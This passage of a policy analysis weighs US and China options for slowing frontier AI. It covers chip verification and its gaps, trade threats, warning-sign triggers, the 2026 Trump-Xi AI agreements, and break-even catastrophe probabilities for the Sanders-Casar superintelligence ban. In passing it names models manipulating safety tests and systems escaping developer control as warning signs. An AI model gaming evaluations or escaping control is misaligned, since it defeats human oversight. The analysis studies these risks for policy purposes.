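Chips are the natural place to start, because few factories can make the advanced ones and frontier training needs many of them. A treaty could limit the number of calculations in a training run, track chips from the factory to the data centre, and check how they are used there. It could also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the limits easier to evade, but a few people working on a new idea would be much harder to detect than a building full of chips.

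Some verification needs no new technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside the staff of labs and data centres, question them and examine the hardware by hand, as inspectors do at nuclear power plants and banks. It argues that this would make secret training runs extremely difficult. The argument is convincing for data centres that inspectors know about, but finding the others would depend on chip records and spies.

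In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) consider how to turn broad goals into specific claims that each side can check. A promise to develop AI responsibly can't be checked, for example, but a limit on the number of calculations in any training run might be. They discuss approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and say the mechanisms vary in maturity.

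Aarne and Petrie propose attaching an extra processor to each AI chip that could report what the chip had done or stop it from breaking agreed rules. With reporting alone, both sides would still have large numbers of unrestricted chips. If the agreement collapsed, they could switch to forbidden work at once, and the race might be extremely dangerous. Blocking would prevent most cheating, but a country that found a way around it could pull far ahead while its rival's chips remained restricted.

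Both countries would have to trust the extra processor. Each might fear that the other had hidden a weakness in the design, or could shut down foreign chips by refusing to approve a software update. One solution is to fit two processors, one from each side, and lock the chip if their outputs differ. Aarne and Petrie think that raising the added cost from something like 5% of the chip's cost to 10% could be tolerable.

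Random testing could catch tampering at the factory. If inspectors take apart one device in every thousand, they have a 63% chance of picking at least one of 1,000 altered devices. The chance is 99% for 5,000 altered devices but only about 10% for 100. Secretly training a frontier model would take a great many altered chips, so random testing is well suited to enforcing a limit on training. It is much less useful against theft, because one compromised device might be enough to copy a finished model.

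Other gaps would remain:

- Existing chips lack the extra processor, and a country could stockpile them or secretly make more.
- As algorithms improve, a training run below the limit may become dangerous.
- Adapting a finished model for a forbidden purpose takes far fewer chips than training it.
- A software flaw could let a cheater unlock large numbers of chips very quickly.

Inspections can still deter cheating despite these gaps. In Aarne and Petrie's model, inspectors only have to find a project before it gives the cheater a large enough lead.

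### Threatening to limit trade

Rivals must join an agreement before they can comply with it. Salib (2026) and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in their essay *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore say the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling", or limits on trade, to get a deal that restrains both countries.

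Aarne and Petrie's model helps show when such a threat would matter. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning a race and China has a 20% chance. Racing is then worth 1.08 to the United States and 0.27 to China, while an equal agreement is worth 1 to each. China should accept an equal agreement without any threat, but the United States would need a concession worth at least 0.08 to join.

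A threat is useful if the agreement on offer is worth less to China than racing. If the deal kept China so far behind that it was worth only 0.2, China would refuse. But if refusing meant trade limits that cut its chance of winning to 10%, racing would be worth about 0.14, and China should sign. A threat could also help if China expected the United States to slow down anyway, since China could then catch up without promising anything.

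But limits that lower China's chance of winning also raise America's. At a 90% chance of winning, racing is worth 1.2 to the United States, which makes an equal agreement less appealing. The threat works only if China believes that the United States will impose the limits if China refuses and lift them if China agrees, and China might reasonably wonder whether a country with a 90% chance of winning would lift them.

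The United States hasn't settled the purpose of its existing technology controls. Rhodium Group describes a choice between bargaining with them and enforcing them robustly. Controls may slow China down, but they give it no reason to sign an agreement if they will stay in place whatever it does.

Trade pressure could also provoke retaliation. Semafor's *China warns US against AI sanctions* reports that Beijing promised "all necessary measures" in response to American threats to penalise Chinese companies accused of distillation. China has leverage because the United States still worries about shortages of Chinese rare earths. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* warned that repeated tariff pauses were eroding the credibility of American tariff threats.

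Unlike Salib, Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* for keeping AI safety out of economic bargaining altogether. She cites a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that safety talks could be another attempt to contain the country. Threatening China's trade to obtain a safety agreement would seem to confirm that suspicion. Thorbecke would settle for each side knowing enough about what the other fears and how it is managing the danger that neither uses suspicion as an excuse for recklessness.

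If an agreement only sets up a channel for reporting accidents, both countries benefit and give up little, so threats could easily do more harm than good. Both would have to give up much more for a long pause, and goodwill is unlikely to be enough. It may be better for them to agree in advance on trade penalties for cheating, which would apply to both, than for one to use trade pressure to make the other sign.

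### Agreeing when to brake

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work despite that distrust. She used to head Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and chaired a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards in that field. She thinks the U.S. and China won't agree soon on censorship, privacy or military AI, but that neither benefits from losing control of a system that can copy itself or build its own successors.

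Wagman would have the two countries agree on warning signs instead of negotiating a permanent speed limit. These signs might include AI doing much more AI research by itself, models becoming better at manipulating safety tests, or an unusual jump in the use of computing power. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, each country would slow or stop specified kinds of work before anyone reached it. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible. Cheating only has to be detectable enough, and its consequences bad enough, that complying is the better choice. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that AI control needs time to keep up with advances in AI, and that the two countries can help provide that time.

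Waiting for warning signs can make a restriction much easier to justify. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the signs will appear, a 20% chance of catastrophe if they do, and no danger otherwise. The overall chance of catastrophe is 5%, which is below the 6.7% threshold in the worked example with q at 0.5, so a pause that starts today isn't justified. If the signs appear, the chance rises to 20%, which is enough to justify starting a pause then.

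Most of Wagman's signs would be hard for a rival to verify because they would first appear inside a company's own systems. Outsiders might notice a jump in computing power, but they wouldn't see that a model had learned to manipulate its tests. Wagman notes that evaluators inside companies don't by themselves assure a rival government, so each side would need access to the evaluators' findings or some other way to check them. The two governments would also have to agree that a sign had appeared, and they would have to do so just when they had the most to lose by stopping.

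International efforts against money laundering are an encouraging precedent in one respect, because they can penalize countries without their consent. The Financial Action Task Force publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and foreign banks become warier of doing business there. Isolating the United States or China in this way would be much harder.

### Whether either side would accept the terms

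Inspectors who could rule out a secret training run would need enough access that they might also learn how a country's labs train their models, which military projects use their chips, or where their security is weak. A government that believes AI will decide the next war has good reason to refuse inspections, even if it intends to comply. Coe and Vaynman found this problem in earlier arms control, and it may be worse for AI because inspectors could learn things that help a rival catch up.

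Checking only a few facts would reveal less than a broader inspection. A device might confirm that a cluster of chips stayed below a limit without disclosing the program the chips ran. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a country caught in a minor violation could temporarily accept more intrusive inspections to rebuild trust.

The other obstacle is that a pause would preserve the American lead over China, which has averaged seven months. In an earlier essay, Goldstein and Salib argued that coming second in an AI race could mean annihilation if war broke out. A country that believes this is unlikely to sign a treaty that keeps it second. If the treaty instead capped AI at the present American level, China could catch up in about seven months at its previous pace, but the United States might then refuse to sign. Goldstein and Salib proposed that both countries back a single leading lab, so that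 neither would come second.

Some terms should still leave both countries better off. If one has an 80% chance of winning and the other 20%, racing is worth 1.35 to the two combined, while the agreement is worth 2. They could divide the difference, perhaps by letting the United States keep part of its lead while China gains access to safe American systems. But governments have nothing to gain from a deal if they believe that winning is worth twice as much to a country as the agreement and that racing carries no risk of catastrophe.

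Suspicion may prevent an agreement even when good terms exist. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union took more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

American public opinion may be less of an obstacle. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly.

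### Where the talks stand

Before Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) predicted little agreement on AI in *AI Safety*, while Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping slowdown unlikely but saw an opportunity to cooperate on the most dangerous risks.

Presidents Trump and Xi met on 24 September. In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) The fact sheet also announced an agreement to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't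 clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi said that the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse, and that AI must stay under human control.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed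 to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work. Their disputes over AI chips and export controls continue (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

| Date | Subject | Form | Limit on AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | Regular dialogue on risks and benefits | White House fact sheet; Xi's support in the Chinese account | None |
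| September 2026 | Channel for AI incidents | White House fact sheet | None |
| November 2026 | Minimum guardrails | Leaders' remarks | None specified |
| November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's remark | None |

In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*. The military understanding would go further, but neither would stop a company from training a more capable model.

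The talks could still help indirectly. If one country used the channel to report that a system had escaped its developer's control, the other might take the danger more seriously. Officials who have handled a few incidents together would also find it easier to negotiate a larger agreement. For now, though, the talks are no reason to assume that China would comply with a pause it hasn't been asked to join.

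### What a higher q is worth

In the worked example, raising q from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the break-even probability from 20% to 6.7%. The table shows how much that increase in q is worth to a government that can always decide not to restrict. The first two columns of gains are in hundredths of the catastrophe loss, and the last assumes a loss of $30 trillion.

| Chance of catastrophe | Net gain from restricting, q at 0.1 | Net gain from restricting, q at 0.5 | Value of raising q |
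|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2.1 | −0.5 | Nothing |
| 10% | −1.4 | 1.0 | $300 billion |
| 20% | 0 | 4.0 | $1.2 trillion |
| 30% | 1.4 | 7.0 | $1.7 trillion |

At 5%, the government wouldn't restrict in either case. At 10%, a restriction is worth having only with the higher q.

Raising q to 0.5 would be hard. Suppose China has a 30% chance of signing and, if it signs, a one-in-three chance of keeping a five-year pause without inspections, so q is 0.1. Good inspections might raise the chance of keeping the pause to about 0.6, which would bring q to 0.18 and the break-even probability to about 15%. Even with those inspections, q would reach 0.5 only if the chance of signing rose to 83%, so verification would have to make China more willing to sign as well as detect cheating.

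Even so, paying for verification can make sense before anyone has agreed to a restriction, and even for a government that wouldn't restrict AI today. In the earlier case, the chance of catastrophe is 5% now, but warning signs have a one-in-four chance of appearing and would raise it to 20%. If the signs appeared, the government would gain nothing by restricting AI with q at 0.1, but would gain $1.2 trillion with q at 0.5. A one-in-four chance of that gain is worth $300 billion today, so a research programme with only a 5% chance of raising q from 0.1 to 0.5 is worth up to $15 billion. If good inspections raised q only to 0.18, having them ready would still be worth about $60 billion.

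Work on verification has to start early because much of it can't be rushed. Aarne and Petrie think a basic system could grow fairly quickly but very high assurance would take time. Both countries would have to examine the designs, and Shih and colleagues stress the need for research that both trust. Meanwhile, factories keep making more chips that inspectors can't easily check. If a verification system takes three years to build and the warning signs appear in two, the government will have to decide while q is still 0.1.

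## Working through a national licensing rule

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States, pause work on the most advanced AI, and then require companies to get a licence for such work. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. But it shows what a national rule might look like and what acting before other countries would involve.

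### What the Act would do about other countries

The pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, as Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before public release. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

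The Act would impose a unilateral restriction, without waiting for China, and require the government to seek a joint one. According to the sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would become American policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world through international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls. The new department would have to work with the State Department on those agreements, but the pause would take effect and continue even if they failed.

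Casar told reporters that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for regulating American companies, but it doesn't address what happens if Chinese companies don't pause.

Another Sanders bill, which would stop the construction of AI data centres, would put more pressure on other countries. According to PC Gamer, it would ban exports of AI hardware to countries without similar protections, including China. A country could presumably regain access by adopting such protections, so it would have a reason to comply. The bill's text, published by govinfo, cites Dario Amodei's support for a joint slowdown as an argument for a national one.

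The Act's limit of 10^25 operations would also miss some capable systems. Epoch AI's figures imply that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, which slightly outscored Grok 4, with about 6 × 10^24 operations. An American company could train a similar model without a charter, unless another part of the Act prohibited it.

### Choosing the inputs

Take a simpler rule than the Act. For five years, any American company that wants to train a frontier model must first get a government licence, and China hosts the only important rivals. The rule could come in three versions:

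- **Alone:** it takes effect whatever China does.
- **Conditional:** it takes effect only once China has agreed to a matching rule, which China might later break.
- **Joint:** both countries adopt the rule and certainly keep it.

The largest uncertainty is how much a catastrophe would cost. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a catastrophe as killing at least 100 million people. About 4% of the world's people are American, so if the deaths were spread evenly across the world, about 4 million Americans would die. American regulators usually value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which makes the loss to the United States at least $40 trillion. If one catastrophe in ten killed everybody, the average loss to the United States would be nearly $400 trillion.

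Nobody has measured most of the other inputs for a licensing rule either, so the ranges below are judgements.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe loss (L) | $20 trillion | $40 trillion | $400 trillion | Most deaths are abroad; or one catastrophe in ten kills everyone |
| Own cost (K) | $30 billion | $100 billion | $300 billion | Roughly a tenth of a year's private AI investment in the United States, up to all of it |
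| Competitive loss (D) | $100 billion | $300 billion | $3 trillion | Some lost sales, up to a lasting loss of power worth a tenth of a year's national output |
| Risk reduction (r) | 10% | 20% | 40% | Officials can refuse a licence only for dangers they know how to detect |
| American share (s) | 60% | 75% | 90% | The American share is lower for models than for computing power |
| Leakage (λ) | 5% | 20% | 50% | Chip controls hold or fail |
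| Relative recklessness (m) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | Chinese systems are less capable at first, but may have weaker safeguards |
| Compliance (q), no agreement | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | The main rival followed in one of four past cases, and might have acted anyway |
| Compliance (q), after China agrees | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.9 | A pause without inspections, up to a rule that asks little more than China would do anyway |

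If the United States acts alone, the central values give an expected cost of $100 billion plus 90% of $300 billion, or $370 billion. If catastrophe were otherwise certain, the rule would avoid a loss of $4.58 trillion on average. The break-even probability is the cost divided by the avoided loss, or 8.1%. The conditional version costs $175 billion and avoids a loss of $7.05 trillion, so its break-even probability is 2.5%. The joint rule costs $100 billion and avoids a loss of $8 trillion, so its break-even probability is 1.3%.

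### Which input matters most

In the next table, one input at a time moves from its low value to its high value while the others stay at their central values. Each cell gives the lowest and highest thresholds that result.

| Input that changes | Alone | Conditional | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive loss (D) | 4.1%–61% | 1.8%–12% | No effect |
| Catastrophe loss (L) | 0.8%–16% | 0.2%–5% | 0.1%–2.5% |
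| Leakage (λ) | 6.4%–17% | 2.4%–2.7% | No effect |
| Risk reduction (r) | 4%–16% | 1.2%–5% | 0.6%–2.5% |
| Relative recklessness (m) | 6.5%–12.5% | 2.4%–2.7% | No effect |
| Own cost (K) | 6.6%–12.4% | 1.5%–5.3% | 0.4%–3.8% |
| Compliance (q) | 6.3%–9.5% | 1.7%–5.5% | No effect |
| American share (s) | 6.9%–9.7% | 2.4%–2.6% | No effect |

Changing the competitive loss moves the threshold for acting alone by 57 percentage points, far more than changing any other input. The size of the catastrophe has a larger proportional effect, but it raises or lowers all three thresholds by the same factor. It can therefore determine whether a licensing rule is worth having at all, but the choice of whether to wait for China depends more on the competitive loss.

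The table varies leakage and recklessness separately, which makes them look less important than they are. If half of the displaced work moves to China and is three times as dangerous there, the lone rule increases the risk on average, so no probability of catastrophe can justify it. The conditional version is still justified if the probability of catastrophe is above 3.3%.

A low threshold doesn't make a version the best choice, because the conditional rule does nothing until China agrees. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10%. The lone rule then has an expected gain of $88 billion, while the conditional rule has a gain of $530 billion once China has agreed. Waiting is better only if China has at least a 17% chance of agreeing. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, China's chance of agreeing has to be at least 44%. Someone very worried about AI may therefore prefer a lone rule even though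 the conditional one passes its test more easily. (This assumes that a lone rule doesn't affect later negotiations, which it might.)

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, opposes the Act. ITIF (2026) argues that China will not stop because the United States does, and that a Chinese lead would damage American competitiveness and security "while doing nothing to eliminate the underlying risks". The argument about China's lead is enough by itself to justify opposing the Act if the competitive loss is large. With a loss of $3 trillion and no chance that China follows, the lone threshold is 74%. The claim about risk is much harder to defend. If Chinese developers are 1.5 times as reckless as American ones, the risk would stay the same only if two-thirds of the displaced work moved to China, which is unlikely while chip controls hold.

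President Trump also treats AI as a winner-take-all race. He told the United Nations that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", according to Roll Call. If so, the large lead is a reason to expect a smaller competitive loss from a few months of licensing reviews.

### When a licence becomes a ban

The Act could cost far more than an ordinary licensing rule. It would prohibit any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", and one of the six characteristics is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors said current models can automate research to build smarter AI. It argues that, by the sponsors' own description, the Act would outlaw systems that frontier labs have already built.

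Suppose withdrawing those systems raised K to $2 trillion and removed 80% of the risk if both countries did it. The joint threshold would rise from 1.3% to 6.3%, and the lone threshold from 8.1% to 12%. If the ban also raised the competitive loss to $3 trillion, the lone threshold would be 26%. The thresholds are higher because the ban's extra cost outweighs the benefit of removing four times as much risk as the licence.

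Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement. His proposal came shortly after METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI's use in research. A bill limited to automated AI research could leave most existing products on sale, so K would be lower. The bill might also remove much of the risk, if such research is the main source of danger. But China's compliance would be harder to check, because the research happens inside companies.

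### Mistakes that change the answer

Even good inputs are easy to combine wrongly. The earlier worked example, which sets the loss from a catastrophe at 100, shows how much difference this mistake makes.

Suppose a government thinks q is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The expected cost and the loss avoided both depend on the average q, which is 0.5, so the correct threshold is 6.7%. Averaging the thresholds for the two values of q, 20% and 2.6%, would wrongly give 11.3%. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the restriction loses 1.4 when q is 0.1 and gains 3.4 when q is 0.9, for an average gain of 1, but a government using the 11.3% threshold would reject it.

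The same government would do even better if it could learn the rival's intentions first. It would then restrict itself only when q was 0.9, raising its average gain from 1 to 1.7. With a $40 trillion catastrophe, that increase is worth $280 billion, which is a strong reason to spend money on intelligence and preliminary talks.

Another mistake is to treat risk and compliance as unrelated, because rivals probably comply more where the danger is greater. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In one, the chance of catastrophe is 2% and q is 0.2. In the other, the danger is plain to both countries, so the chance of catastrophe is 18% and q is 0.8. Putting the average chance of 10% and the average q of 0.5 into the formula gives an expected benefit of 3. Calculating the benefit separately for each situation gives 0.36 and 7.56, which average 3.96.

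If the relative danger in the two situations stays the same, this difference lowers the average chance of catastrophe needed to justify the restriction from 6.7% to 5.1%. Someone who puts the average at 6% should therefore support the restriction instead of opposing it. If rivals instead complied less where the danger was greater, swapping the two values of q, the benefit would be 2.04 and the threshold would be 9.8%.

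People also mistakenly compare national costs with worldwide benefits. In the worked example, suppose 100 is the loss to the whole world, and the country adopting the restriction bears the costs of 1 and 2. If that country counts only a quarter of the world's loss, L falls to 25. The joint threshold then rises from 2% to 8%, and the lone threshold rises from 30% to 120%, so no probability of catastrophe justifies acting alone.

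A government can choose either viewpoint, but it should use the same one for costs and benefits. If it counts everyone's losses from a catastrophe, it should also count what other countries gain when it falls behind. Suppose half of the competitive loss is business that moves to a rival. From the world's point of view, D then falls from 2 to 1, and the threshold for acting alone falls from 30% to 20%.

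### Comparing the thresholds with expert estimates

The 2023 survey of machine learning researchers is one of the largest sources of estimates. Different groups of respondents answered differently worded questions. The Forecasting Research Institute also collected estimates in a 2022 tournament, where AI specialists and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of predicting world events) gave probabilities and debated them. The last column below compares each estimate with the central thresholds for the licensing rule, which are 8.1% alone, 2.5% conditional and 1.3% joint.

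| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer | Versions it would justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5% | Conditional and joint |
| Machine learning researchers, 2023 | Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | Median 10% | All three |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, at some point before 2100 | Median 2.1% | Joint |
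| AI specialists, 2022 | The same | Median 12% | All three |

The 2023 survey shows how sensitive such answers are to wording. The median probability that AI causes extinction or disempowerment through loss of control was twice the median for AI causing them in any way, though the narrower outcome can't be more likely. On the central values, that difference alone would change a typical researcher's view of a rule adopted by one country alone. Both sets of estimates also predate the rapid progress of 2026.

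More recent evidence mostly comes from individuals or doesn't include a probability. A leading Anthropic researcher puts the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). In a November survey, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). That policy preference is consistent with very different probabilities, since a researcher who puts the risk at 2% could support a joint slowdown while one who puts it at 20% could oppose a lone one.

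The formula uses the chance of a catastrophe that the rule could affect, but the surveys cover decades or have no time limit, so their estimates need adjusting before use. If only a fifth of a 5% risk falls within the rule's five years, the relevant figure is 1%, which isn't enough to justify even the joint version.

The other adjustment works in the opposite direction, because the machine learning researchers were considering extinction or something comparably bad, while the central loss of $40 trillion is for a catastrophe that kills 100 million people. At $10 million a life, the death of every American would be a loss of about $3,400 trillion, or 85 times as much. The lone threshold then falls from 8.1% to about 0.1%, well below a 1% chance. Even with a competitive loss of $3 trillion, the threshold is only 0.7%. It is reasonable to object that no country could pay $3,400 trillion, more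 than a century of American output, to avoid a risk. But most of the costs would still be small compared with a much lower figure.

For people who fear extinction, then, the main question is whether a lone rule would reduce the risk at all. The campaign group ControlAI wants a global prohibition on superintelligence, but in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* it opposes a ban on new American data centres because superintelligence could still be developed and the United States would have disarmed unilaterally. It prefers conditional agreements that leave no country "stranded".

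Others support a different version because they disagree about the danger, the cost or the rival:

- **A lone rule** suits someone who thinks catastrophe is likely and that most displaced work would not move abroad. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the Act in a personal capacity, calls existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. If that means a probability above 50%, it is well above the central threshold for acting alone.
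- **A temporary rule** suits someone who accepts the danger but thinks a permanent ban costs too much. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus takes roughly this position. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes a permanent, unilateral ban but says the country may need a temporary pause, perhaps for years, and certainly needs an AI agency.
- **A joint rule** suits someone who puts the risk at around 2%, as well as someone much more worried who thinks partial measures would fail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes the second view and calls an international halt the only acceptable way to deal with the risk of an AI takeover.
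- **No new restriction** suits someone who thinks the danger is small or the cost of slowing down is very large. ITIF calls many of the worst risks speculative and expects more capable AI to speed up medical research and lower costs for families.

Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, has called for an agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards". Such an agreement would be much easier to justify than a ban, since a 2% chance of catastrophe is enough to justify the joint licensing rule. Basic standards would probably cost less than that rule but also remove less risk, so their threshold could be higher or lower.
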